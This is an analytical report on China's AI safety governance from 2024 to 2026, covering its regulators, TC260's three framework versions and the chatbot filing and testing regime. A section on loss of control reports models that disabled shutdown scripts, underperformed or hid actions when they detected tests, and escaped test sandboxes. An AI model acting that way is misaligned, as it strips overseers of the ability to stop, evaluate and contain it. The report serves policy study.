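# China's AI safety governance from 2024 to 2026, compared with the relaxation of rules in the United States and Europe

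## The question, and how China makes rules for AI

China governs artificial intelligence through many separate laws, ministry rules, technical standards and policy papers, and has no general AI law. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), started out controlling online content and now also supervises data, algorithms and the chatbots that companies offer to the public. Between 2024 and 2026 the CAC and other Chinese bodies kept adding rules and standards, while the United States and the European Union withdrew, delayed or softened some of theirs.

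In the United States, the change came with the second Trump administration, which by June 2025 had renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted the administration's emphasis on AI's opportunities over safety concerns. In May 2026, Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official for China policy, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that senior figures in the administration had mocked AI safety, but that the administration began to take it more seriously after Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a model with dangerous capabilities. In Europe, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

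China is the natural test of whether this retreat was worldwide. Its developers compete directly with American ones, so if the AI race pushes governments to drop safety rules, Beijing should have felt the same pressure. Chinese specialists also knew what was happening abroad. Slides from a Chinese standards institute, circulated by the European standards project SESEC (2025), listed both American deregulation and an EU that was considering "easing" its rules. If China relaxed its rules too, a common cause becomes likely, whereas a tightening would make the Western change look more like the result of local politics. However, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces a Chinese cycle since 2017 in which leaders loosen control of technology companies when they think the country is behind and tighten it when they feel strong. A tightening after 2024 could therefore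 reflect confidence as much as worry about safety.

### Who writes the rules

The Communist Party sets the direction, and state bodies work out the rules. Xi Jinping called in 2018 for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, but Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found no sign that Xi had shaped the individual rules. State media did not credit him with them, and many provisions came from Chinese academics and think tanks. Party commissions sit between Xi and the ministries. The most important one for AI regulation is the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi used to chair it, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) serves as its office.

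The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the major development plans, such as the 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, passes laws and ratifies treaties. It amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the Party's cyberspace office and the legislature's legal commission as the amendment's principal drafters. The Standing Committee ratified the agreement that founds the World AI Cooperation Organization on 6 November 2026, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

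Almost all of the detailed AI rules come from the tier below. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's 2026 guide to this bureaucracy, describes the CAC as the lead author and enforcer of the binding rules. The CAC runs algorithm registration, assesses AI services before launch and leads enforcement campaigns. Other ministries sign its rules and police their own areas. The Ministry of Public Security handles AI fraud and other crimes, and the market regulator handles misleading commercial claims. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership also assigned the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across ministries. The government never announced this role, and Sheehan cannot say how well it works.

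The CAC relies on TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, for technical detail. The two are closely linked, as TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, is also a deputy director of the CAC, according to an agenda published by SESEC (2026). In spring 2026 the committee set up a working group on AI security under Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (SESEC, *TC260 Standards Week 2026*).

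The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), by contrast, is responsible for building up the AI industry. In April 2026, MIIT official Du Guangda set out five priorities, with industrial application first and safety governance fourth. He called manufacturing the "main battlefield" for industrial application. MIIT also has its own AI standards committee. TechNode's *China’s Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) reports that the committee had 41 members at its founding, including managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Its remit includes AI risk management, where it overlaps with TC260. By April 2026 the committee had issued 23 standards and was preparing 261 more, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*, which describes an "intensifying AI standards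 race within China".

The order in which agencies sign a document roughly indicates which has more power. The CAC signed the 2023 rules on generative AI first and the NDRC second. MIIT is listed first and the CAC second on the 2024 national guide to AI industry standards, which CSET, a Washington research centre, translated as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*. The rivalry between MIIT and the CAC has limits, since MIIT co-signs the CAC's AI rules and MIIT's think tanks do much of the technical work behind them.

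### From law to pledge

Chinese AI documents differ widely in legal force, but English-language coverage often calls all of them "regulations". The table ranks them from strongest to weakest.

| Instrument | Issued by | AI example | What a firm risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, with an article on AI since January 2026 | Fines of up to RMB 10 million (about $1.4 million) for operators of critical infrastructure, RMB 2 million for others, for general security failures |
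| Departmental rule | CAC, usually with other ministries | Interim Measures on generative AI services, 2023 | Removal of the product, and penalties under the laws behind the rule |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | Standardization Administration | GB 45438-2025, on labels for AI-generated content | A ban on selling or providing the product |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standardization Administration | Basic security requirements for generative AI services | No direct penalty, but possible failure in the CAC's checks before launch |
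| Technical framework | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework | No penalty |
| Policy opinion | State Council | Opinions on the "AI+" initiative, August 2025 | No legal penalty |
| Voluntary pledge | Companies | AI safety commitments, December 2024 | Damage to reputation at most |

A rule's legal rank is a poor guide to how much it affects companies in practice. The amended Cybersecurity Law ranks highest, and its maximum fines for general security failures rose tenfold for critical infrastructure and twentyfold for everyone else, according to DLA Piper's *China amendments to cybersecurity law effective 1 January 2026* (2025). But its new Article 20 only commits the state to support AI and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and supervision. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the article creates no detailed duties for companies.

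Regulators enforce departmental rules more strictly. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, they took down more than 3,500 AI products, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. That number includes mini programs and small apps, so it is weak evidence of pressure on the large developers. Another campaign, in April 2026, targeted services that had skipped the mandatory filing or left out the required labels.

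China Justice Observer's *Standardization Law* explains that nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard, while recommended standards are voluntary. This distinction is less clear for AI. Every model must be filed with the CAC before it can legally launch in China, and the CAC judges it against its standards, so a developer that ignores the recommended standard for generative AI puts its launch at risk.

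Non-binding documents can also gain force over time. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the Framework a governance "toolbox" through which the CAC keeps its influence without issuing new binding law. TC260 now uses the Framework's list of risks to plan new standards. State Council opinions don't bind companies, but the leadership uses them to tell every ministry and province what it wants. Liaoning province responded to the AI+ campaign even before the State Council issued its AI+ opinions, with a plan for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

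### Narrow rules instead of one AI act

The EU's AI Act tries to cover all uses of AI in one statute, whereas Chinese regulators write a rule for one group of products and add another when they find a gap. Sheehan calls this method "vertical and iterative". New rules can follow quickly. The CAC and two ministries finalised a rule on deep synthesis, the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By April 2023 the CAC had drafted another rule for nearly the same technology, because the first suited fake images and video better than text.

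This approach lets officials learn on the job. When CAC staff first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly understood so little of the technology that the companies resorted to metaphors. The CAC also reuses its tools. The 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms created a registry in which developers report how they train and use an algorithm, and both later rules relied on it. This burdens companies, some of which had to make more than five filings for a single app.

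In June 2023, the State Council announced that it would start drafting a general AI law. The government then put the plan off while it concentrated on catching up with the United States, and the newsletter AI Safety in China later saw "no rush" in the official legislative plans. But in March 2026, the head of the NPC Standing Committee promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). In May, the State Council planned to accelerate a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). An NDRC official repeated the promise on 3 November, but Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national AI statute. Lawmakers also continued to work on narrower laws. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which they took up in August,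 has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

China has no single AI act, which complicates any comparison with Europe. The EU could delay a large part of its AI obligations by changing dates in one act. China would have to relax its rules in other ways, such as softening a draft before it becomes final or making checks before launch more lenient. Because China issues its AI rules in separate documents, a long list of new ones is weak evidence of stricter control.

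### One word, four aims

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". When the two are distinguished, according to the news outlet Sixth Tone, AI safety concerns human control over AI, and AI security concerns matters such as content and cybersecurity. Translators switch between the two words. For example, HSF Kramer's overview of Chinese AI law translates the title of TC260's Framework once with "Safety" and once with "Security".

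"Safety" can refer to at least four aims. Content control keeps what AI systems produce within the Communist Party's limits on speech. User protection deals with harms to individuals, such as addiction, fraud or unfair pricing. Cybersecurity deals with attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them. Catastrophe prevention deals with large-scale harm, for instance from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, or from loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

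Chinese regulators have paid by far the most attention to content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that violations of "core socialist values" come first among the 31 risks covered by the standard for generative AI. According to Sheehan, the CAC has broadened its focus over roughly the past two years to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human help.

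Observers disagree about how much catastrophic risk now matters in Chinese AI safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment read the December 2024 pledge as a sign of "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on safeguards. The China Media Project objects that ten of the seventeen companies it counts as signatories also contributed to the generative AI standards, and concludes that "safety" in the pledge probably means political security first. The overlap supports this reading but does not prove it, because a company that tests its model for forbidden political answers can also test it for dangerous abilities. Sheehan said on ChinaTalk in May 2026 that Chinese companies' testing for such risks was nowhere near the American level, and he linked this to the heavy load of compliance work they already do for the state.

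### The position at the start of 2024

China had three binding sets of AI rules in force in January 2024. The oldest, on recommendation algorithms, had applied since March 2022. It grew out of a Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news apps, which used software to choose what people read. The rules required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which was too vague to enforce. They also gave users the right to switch recommendations off, and platforms did add that option. Other provisions restricted price discrimination and protected delivery workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm.

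The deep synthesis rule followed in January 2023, requiring real-name registration for users and visible labels on synthetic content that could mislead the public. The Interim Measures on generative AI, issued in July 2023, cover services offered to the public but not research that stays inside a company or laboratory. The CAC's first draft had required training data to be true, accurate, objective and diverse, which no developer of a large language model could guarantee. Scholars objected in public, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final text was much milder.

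By 2024, China thus had well-established controls on content. Users had some specific rights, and general laws on networks and data covered cybersecurity. China had no binding AI rules to prevent catastrophe. A government-linked expert committee had called in 2021 for humans to keep control over AI, and in late 2023 Beijing published its Global AI Governance Initiative and sent a delegation to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

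Starting the comparison in January 2024 also favors the conclusion that China tightened, because rules were being loosened at the time. Growth had dropped to 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment had passed 21% in mid-2023, and ChatGPT had convinced the leadership that China was behind. Singer and Sheehan place the whole period from late 2022 to early 2025 in a phase of loosening, so their cycle alone would predict some tightening afterwards, though it doesn't clearly predict how much. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 restored confidence in the country's AI while the economy stayed weak. For the first time since 2017, the two forces behind the cycle conflicted, with confidence in AI favoring tighter rules and the weak economy favoring looser ones.

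## The AI Safety Governance Framework and its three versions

TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, the second on 15 September 2025 and the third on 14 September 2026. In each version the committee lists the dangers it sees in AI and recommends ways to reduce them. The recommendations are voluntary, but TC260 has turned some of them into standards. They also cover catastrophic risks, which were missing from China's binding rules in early 2024.

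TC260 wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) partly for diplomatic reasons, to carry out Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. For version 2.0, TC260 worked with the national computer emergency response centre. That version's acknowledgements name research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). The official announcement of version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre among the drafters. The CAC guided the work. The text is therefore probably close to the regulator's own thinking, with input from companies that would have to carry it out.

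### From risk to guideline

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with principles and then sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks are flaws in the technology itself. TC260 lists 17 across models, algorithms, data and computing facilities, including made-up answers, poisoned training data and back doors in chips. Application risks arise when people use AI carelessly or to do harm. For example, an attacker with little skill can now order a complex cyberattack in plain language. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including AI escaping human control.

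Derivative risks are the newest class. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 1.0 concentrated on inherent and application risks and version 2.0 added derivative ones.

After the risks, TC260 lists technical countermeasures under the same classes, so that a reader can look up a risk and find the proposed remedy. The governance measures that follow are mostly addressed to the state and cover laws, standards, testing capacity and international cooperation. The main text ends with guidelines for four groups: those who develop models, those who build and deploy applications, those who run the applications and those who use them.

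The treatment of loss of control in version 2.0 shows how these parts connect. The risk is that an AI system suddenly becomes far more intelligent, acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. The technical countermeasures include "circuit breakers", which cut a system off, and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The governance measures include a system of AI safety assessment, which could find dangerous abilities before a model reaches the public. In an appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 also instructs those who build and run AI systems to set up human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. Version 3.0 goes further, and companies should build safety into a product's design, development, launch, operation and retirement, according to a state media report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

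Some of these recommendations are much easier to act on than others. A developer can install a cut-off switch, but a working assessment system needs agreed ways to measure dangerous abilities. Sheehan and Singer point out that the science of measuring them is immature in China and everywhere else.

### What changed from one version to the next

Version 2.0 kept the first version's structure and added detail to each part, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The largest changes in version 3.0 concern AI agents and robots.

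| Topic | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control | The same scenario after a sudden "leap" in intelligence; a new principle on preventing it | Signs of recursive self-improvement; a box on models that resist shutdown or hide abilities |
| Biological and other weapons | AI makes such weapons easier to obtain | Extremists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from AI | Biological risks; a call for shared norms on catastrophic risk |
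| Open models | No substantial discussion of open weights | Flaws spread to other models; criminals can train malicious ones | Users can remove safeguards; developers cannot repair every copy |
| Labour | A brief mention of changing views on employment | A large fall in demand for traditional labour | Effects on the structure of society |
| Agents | No separate category | No separate category | Four kinds of risk and an appendix on managing them |
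| Embodied AI (robots, vehicles) | No separate category | No separate category | Four kinds of risk |
| Risk grading | No grading system | Grading by three factors | The same factors, with measures to match the grade |

The framework has addressed catastrophic risk since version 1.0, and version 2.0 covered it in more depth. *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, credited version 1.0 with "substantial treatment" of the risks of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, later wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations, which slightly overstates what was new in that version.

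In version 2.0, TC260 acknowledged that AI training takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. It warned that terrorists could access this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up outside documents before it answers. One proposed countermeasure is to keep sensitive weapons data out of the training material. This would reduce what the model itself knows, but it would do little about the documents it looks up later, which is the route TC260 had warned about. For the period after version 3.0, Lee (2026) writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the CAC's latest framework recognises both biological risks from AI and loss of control.

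The framework also became blunter about work, which is unusual for a government that wants AI in every industry. In version 1.0, TC260 wrote vaguely that AI was changing traditional views on employment, fertility and education. A year later it wrote that labour was losing value as a factor of production and that demand for traditional labour was falling significantly. It also warned that people who rely on AI could lose the ability to learn and create independently.

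### Loss of control, from scenario to incident

Within two years, the framework's wording on loss of control shifted from future possibilities to present developments. In 2024 the committee, TC260, could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In 2025 it added a sudden "leap" in intelligence as a trigger. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 says AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning that models learn and optimise themselves, which speeds up their own progress. It asks for vigilance over whether the technology will outrun human foresight and control.

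Version 3.0 also has a box on what TC260 calls unexpected autonomous behaviour. The committee cites industry reports of three kinds of incident:

- Some models received an instruction to shut down and kept working, after they had changed or disabled the shutdown script.
- Others noticed that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a better evaluation.
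- Some models that were trying to raise their test scores broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems.

TC260 names no companies, but two cases of the last kind, or close to it, had occurred that summer. In July, OpenAI agents escaped and intruded on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The evidence in the box is second-hand, and TC260 reports no tests of its own there. The committee nevertheless lists this behaviour with hallucination among the inherent flaws of models, and keeps escape from human control as a separate, derivative risk. A developer who finds such an escape far-fetched can therefore still treat a disabled shutdown script as an ordinary defect.

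The incidents also cast doubt on the remedies in version 2.0. One-click control fails if the model can rewrite the code that implements it, and an assessment fails if the model detects it and hides its capabilities. TC260 acknowledges this in version 3.0, writing that such behaviour poses new challenges for interrupting AI systems and testing them reliably.

Version 2.0 introduced "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" as a governance principle. According to an expert interpretation on the CAC's website, which referred to AI "breaking loose", the principle should guard against risks to human survival and development. Version 3.0 starts with a more practical concern, agents whose behaviour gets out of control, and then calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. "Trustworthy application" is about adoption.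 TC260 wants people all over the world to use AI with confidence, and presents control as a condition for that.

The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), helps explain why the principle covers such different events. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. In general usage, it can mean that a machine stops working according to its rules or to human wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage the machine. A delivery robot that runs into a wall is out of control only in the first sense. Chinese officials who warn of *shikong* may mean either kind of failure, so the number of such warnings is a poor measure of concern about human extinction.

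### Grading risks

Version 2.0 introduced a method for grading risks, and version 3.0 has an appendix on it. The grade depends on what the system is for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. A chatbot that recommends films to a few thousand users would rank low on all three. An agent that controls the pumps of a city's waterworks would rank high for its purpose and probably for its intelligence, even if only one city used it. TC260 wants regulators in each sector to adapt the method to their own field, since a health ministry and a transport ministry will judge the same model differently.

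Sheehan and Singer found the method in version 2.0 "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Intelligence has no agreed unit of measurement. Scale is hard to measure when a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone can then run a copy without telling the developer.

Grading can loosen rules as well as tighten them. In a longer version of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen described a "dynamic balance" in which regulators require more safety measures where the risk is high and fewer where it is low. A Chinese regulator could use this to justify lighter treatment for most AI products while concentrating on a few dangerous ones.

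### Agents, robots and sandboxes

Most of the new material in version 3.0 follows from an observation in its preface that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. An agent can do damage that a chatbot cannot, because it has accounts, tools and a memory. TC260 warns that an agent with stolen credentials or too many permissions can carry out sensitive operations. The agent can also misread what the user wants, or an attacker can replace its goal. Its tools and memory may be poisoned, and its memory can also leak private data.

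The appendix on managing agents' risks is the longest of the three. TC260 had prepared for it with a 90-page report on the subject, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarised. The report covers an agent's perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats with a remedy for each. Most of the threats are near-term operational problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to the next. But the remedies include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI took as a sign that the drafters were also somewhat concerned about loss of human control.

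Embodied AI has its own list of risks. Someone can fool a robot's sensors, or a hallucination in the underlying model can make the robot injure someone. Care robots may overstep physical boundaries or make people emotionally dependent. In warehouses, factories and traffic systems, one machine's failure can spread through the whole group. Wen considers the separate treatment of agents and robots a structural change in governance, because AI's actions in virtual space now have effects in the physical world.

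In the part on cybersecurity, TC260 distinguishes attackers who use AI from AI that attacks without being told to. In the second case, an agent with a legitimate task oversteps the rules to complete it, works out an attack by itself and breaks into another system. TC260 says this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. It also expects traditional defences to fail because they are built around fixed rules and known malware samples, while AI can change its tactics during an attack.

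Version 3.0 also promotes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision, with more room for mistakes than the normal rules allow. TC260 wants these to be "flexible, dynamic and controllable". Li Yangchun, a deputy director at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told state media that the sandbox leaves AI developers room to make errors and correct them. Li also described three layers of checks, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review and spot-check. A sandbox can add supervision to previously unsupervised products or relieve companies of existing duties, depending on how regulators use it.

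### Innovation comes first

In the sentence that introduces the principles of version 3.0, TC260 calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and also calls for active research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Western readers may find these commitments hard to reconcile, but the official position is that they support each other. Wen said that without safety, innovation could become a destructive force.

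The commitment on catastrophic risk is modest. TC260 proposes to study norms that others could agree on, but does not state what those norms should contain, such as which abilities a developer should never release. It names the World AI Cooperation Organization as one forum for international work on AI governance. By contrast, its support for innovation includes a concrete measure, the sandbox.

The inherent risks also include a geopolitical one, listed after flaws in chips and software. TC260 complains that "certain countries" use export controls to block the global AI supply chain, which could cut Chinese users off from chips, software, tools and services. It names no country but is obviously referring to the United States. The entry shows how broadly TC260 uses the word *anquan*. A shortage of American chips would count as a safety risk, even though it might well slow the development of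 the dangerous abilities described in the same document.

### A document without legal force

Experts differ on how much the Framework's lack of legal force matters. Wen calls it a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies, and says companies can win users' trust by following it. This is plausible because developers need the CAC's approval before launch, but Wen was predicting what regulators may do.

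Sheehan and Singer see the Framework as a sign of what China's AI policy community thinks and a preview of technical standards. They compare it to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Both frameworks are voluntary, but they expect China to turn its own into binding requirements much faster.

This reading depends on whom the Framework is for, because its warnings about catastrophe could be meant for foreign readers if it mainly serves diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main audience is domestic, and the standards that followed version 1.0 support their conclusion. Version 2.0 also came out during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event. The UN General Assembly met a week later, but China presented a different initiative there, on spreading AI through the economy. TC260 did publish official English translations, and version 1.0 refers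 to an international initiative, which suggests that the Framework is also meant for readers abroad.

A risk can appear in every version of the Framework without becoming a priority for the officials who enforce the law. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, far more than regulators have pursued in practice. In a May 2026 ChinaTalk discussion, one participant cited version 2.0 as one sign that AI safety had risen on the government's agenda, but thought that officials had not yet made up their minds about it. According to Lee, the Chinese community working on frontier risk is small and has far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

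The framework's countermeasures can be thin, as they are for open models. In version 2.0, TC260 warned that flaws in an open base model spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can retrain such a model for malicious purposes. As a technical countermeasure, it said developers should strengthen the assessment of flaws that spread from foundation models and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying. It addresses the first danger in general terms and does not address the second, since a criminal can misuse a model that has no flaws.

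The analysis in version 3.0 is better. TC260 compares closed and open models and finds weaknesses in both. One company designs a closed model's safeguards, which outsiders can hardly check and users cannot adjust. With an open model, anyone can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair all the copies. The inability to repair them is the strongest argument for testing a model thoroughly before its weights go online. Such testing matters a great deal for China, whose strongest developers release many of their models openly. State television's interviewer said that version 3.0 also draws "red lines" for downloading and using open models, but the framework is not binding, so these are only advice until a regulator adopts them.

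In the Chinese text of version 3.0, TC260 devotes about eleven pages to the risks and about six to the technical countermeasures. The countermeasures for derivative risks, which include escape from human control, take up roughly one page.

### Which recommendations became standards

After the release of version 1.0, SESEC's *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework* predicted that new Chinese standards would largely follow it. In January 2025, four months after the release, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to put the Framework into practice. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that frontier risks appeared in such plans.

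The clearest success is the mandatory labelling standard of 2025, though it is only partly due to the Framework, because the deep synthesis rule already required some labels. AI Safety in China pointed out that the first national standards on AI security, also from 2025, addressed current harms but not frontier risks.

TC260 followed up Version 2.0 just as quickly. On 22 September 2025, a week after its release, the committee published guidelines on how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the guidelines did not explicitly address frontier risks. On 25 September, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on risk grading. In January 2026, its secretariat issued a draft guide for comment, part of a series of voluntary practice guides, with general security guidance for AI applications. The drafters included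 government centres for health, education, transport and emergency management, two of the largest state banks, Alibaba and Huawei. This mix fits TC260's wish for each sector to adapt the Framework to its own needs.

Ideas about human control have advanced furthest for agents. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines under which users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Version 2.0 of the Framework already included the principle of human control, but the appendix on agents came in version 3.0, four months after the guidelines.

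The recommendations on weapons data and emergency cut-offs have no comparable record of becoming standards. Testing also lags behind, according to the drafters. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, told state media in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of a model's safeguards.

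## Filing and testing before a public AI service may launch

Companies can ignore the Framework, but they must file with the CAC before they offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public. They test the service themselves and submit the results. If the regulator accepts the results, it adds the service to a public list, which had 1,245 entries at the end of October 2026. Filing is the government's main way to influence an AI model before its release. However, the tests mostly concern what a model writes, and none measures whether it could help someone build a weapon.

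### Which services have to file

The Interim Measures of 2023, which the CAC issued with six other agencies, apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or internal use, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) pointed out. A bank can therefore give its staff a model, and a laboratory can train and test one, without filing it. According to Concordia AI, Chinese legal and industry experts wrote in *Science* that the country's rules also exempt the open release of models, though they suggested more caution with frontier models.

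A public AI service must file only if it has "public opinion attributes" or the ability to mobilise society. These criteria are vague, and the long list of filed services suggests that the CAC reads them broadly.

The Interim Measures require all providers to uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, deal fairly in business, respect individuals' rights, and be adequately transparent and reliable (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Providers must also train on lawful data, protect minors and set up a way to handle complaints.

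The duty to be accurate is fairly mild. In China's first case about an AI hallucination, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service rather than a product, according to Legal 500. A provider is therefore liable only if it was at fault, for example by failing to take reasonable technical measures against errors or to tell users about the system's limits.

### How a chatbot gets through

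A company in Hangzhou that has trained its own language model has to make two filings before offering it to the public as a text chatbot, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). It files the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service through the CAC's provincial office.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a recommended national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, sets the test requirements for the service. The standard, better known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, so some of the companies that take the tests also helped set them. The standard builds on TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document, and keeps its main numerical requirements.

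| What the company checks | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | – | 4,000 items | 96% clean |
| Training data, scanned by software | – | 10% of the data | 98% clean |
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 questions on 31 risks | 1,000 questions checked by people, 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions on 17 risks | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
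| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The company first checks its training data. It samples every source, such as a website or an open dataset, before and after collecting data from it. If more than 5% of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company must drop the source. It then filters all the remaining data and takes the samples shown in the table. A training set of a billion documents could meet the stricter pass mark, 98%, with 20 million bad documents still in it.

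The standard also requires consent from everyone whose personal information is in the training data, and forbids the company from infringing copyright. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter provisions when Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

Next, the company writes its own question banks, which it should update at least once a month. It puts the questions to the model and counts the acceptable answers. The answers must come straight from the model, before any other software has processed them, so the company can't pass by adding a word filter to a badly trained model. The company still needs a filter, for which the standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. It also has to monitor what users type.

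A model can't pass by refusing sensitive questions either; it has to give answers that the reviewers accept. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age and health. A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese history would refuse too many of them.

The company writes up the results in an assessment report. Under the 2024 document, it could do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm, and it had to give a conclusion on every provision. If it did not meet a provision, it could show that another measure had the same effect or explain how it planned to comply. The company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legality all had to sign an in-house report, though one person could fill two of these roles.

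The company applies through the provincial office, and the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) completes the filing. The CAC then publishes the new entry, and the chatbot must show its model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on its product page, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

A second company that builds an app on the Hangzhou model only has to register with the local cyberspace office, provided the model is filed and the app calls it directly. The 2024 document also required anyone building on another company's foundation model to choose a filed one, which kept unfiled foreign models out of public services.

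After launch, the Hangzhou company should repeat its own safety assessment whenever it makes an important update. Companies also file some changes with the regulator. In November 2026, Apple completed a filing that extended its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). But the CAC announced only one changed filing for September and October. Developers update their models much more often than that, so most updates probably receive only the company's own assessment.

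The 2025 standard is looser than the 2024 document in places. In 2024, a provider had to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the 2025 standard, companies set the number themselves. The drafters also dropped an assessment of whether the supply of chips and software was secure, but they added regular checks for back doors in models and a section on AI that runs on the user's own device. Overall, the tests changed little, although their legal rank rose from a committee document to a national standard.

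### How many services have filed

The number of filed services has grown every year, and the number of registered apps has grown even faster since 2024.

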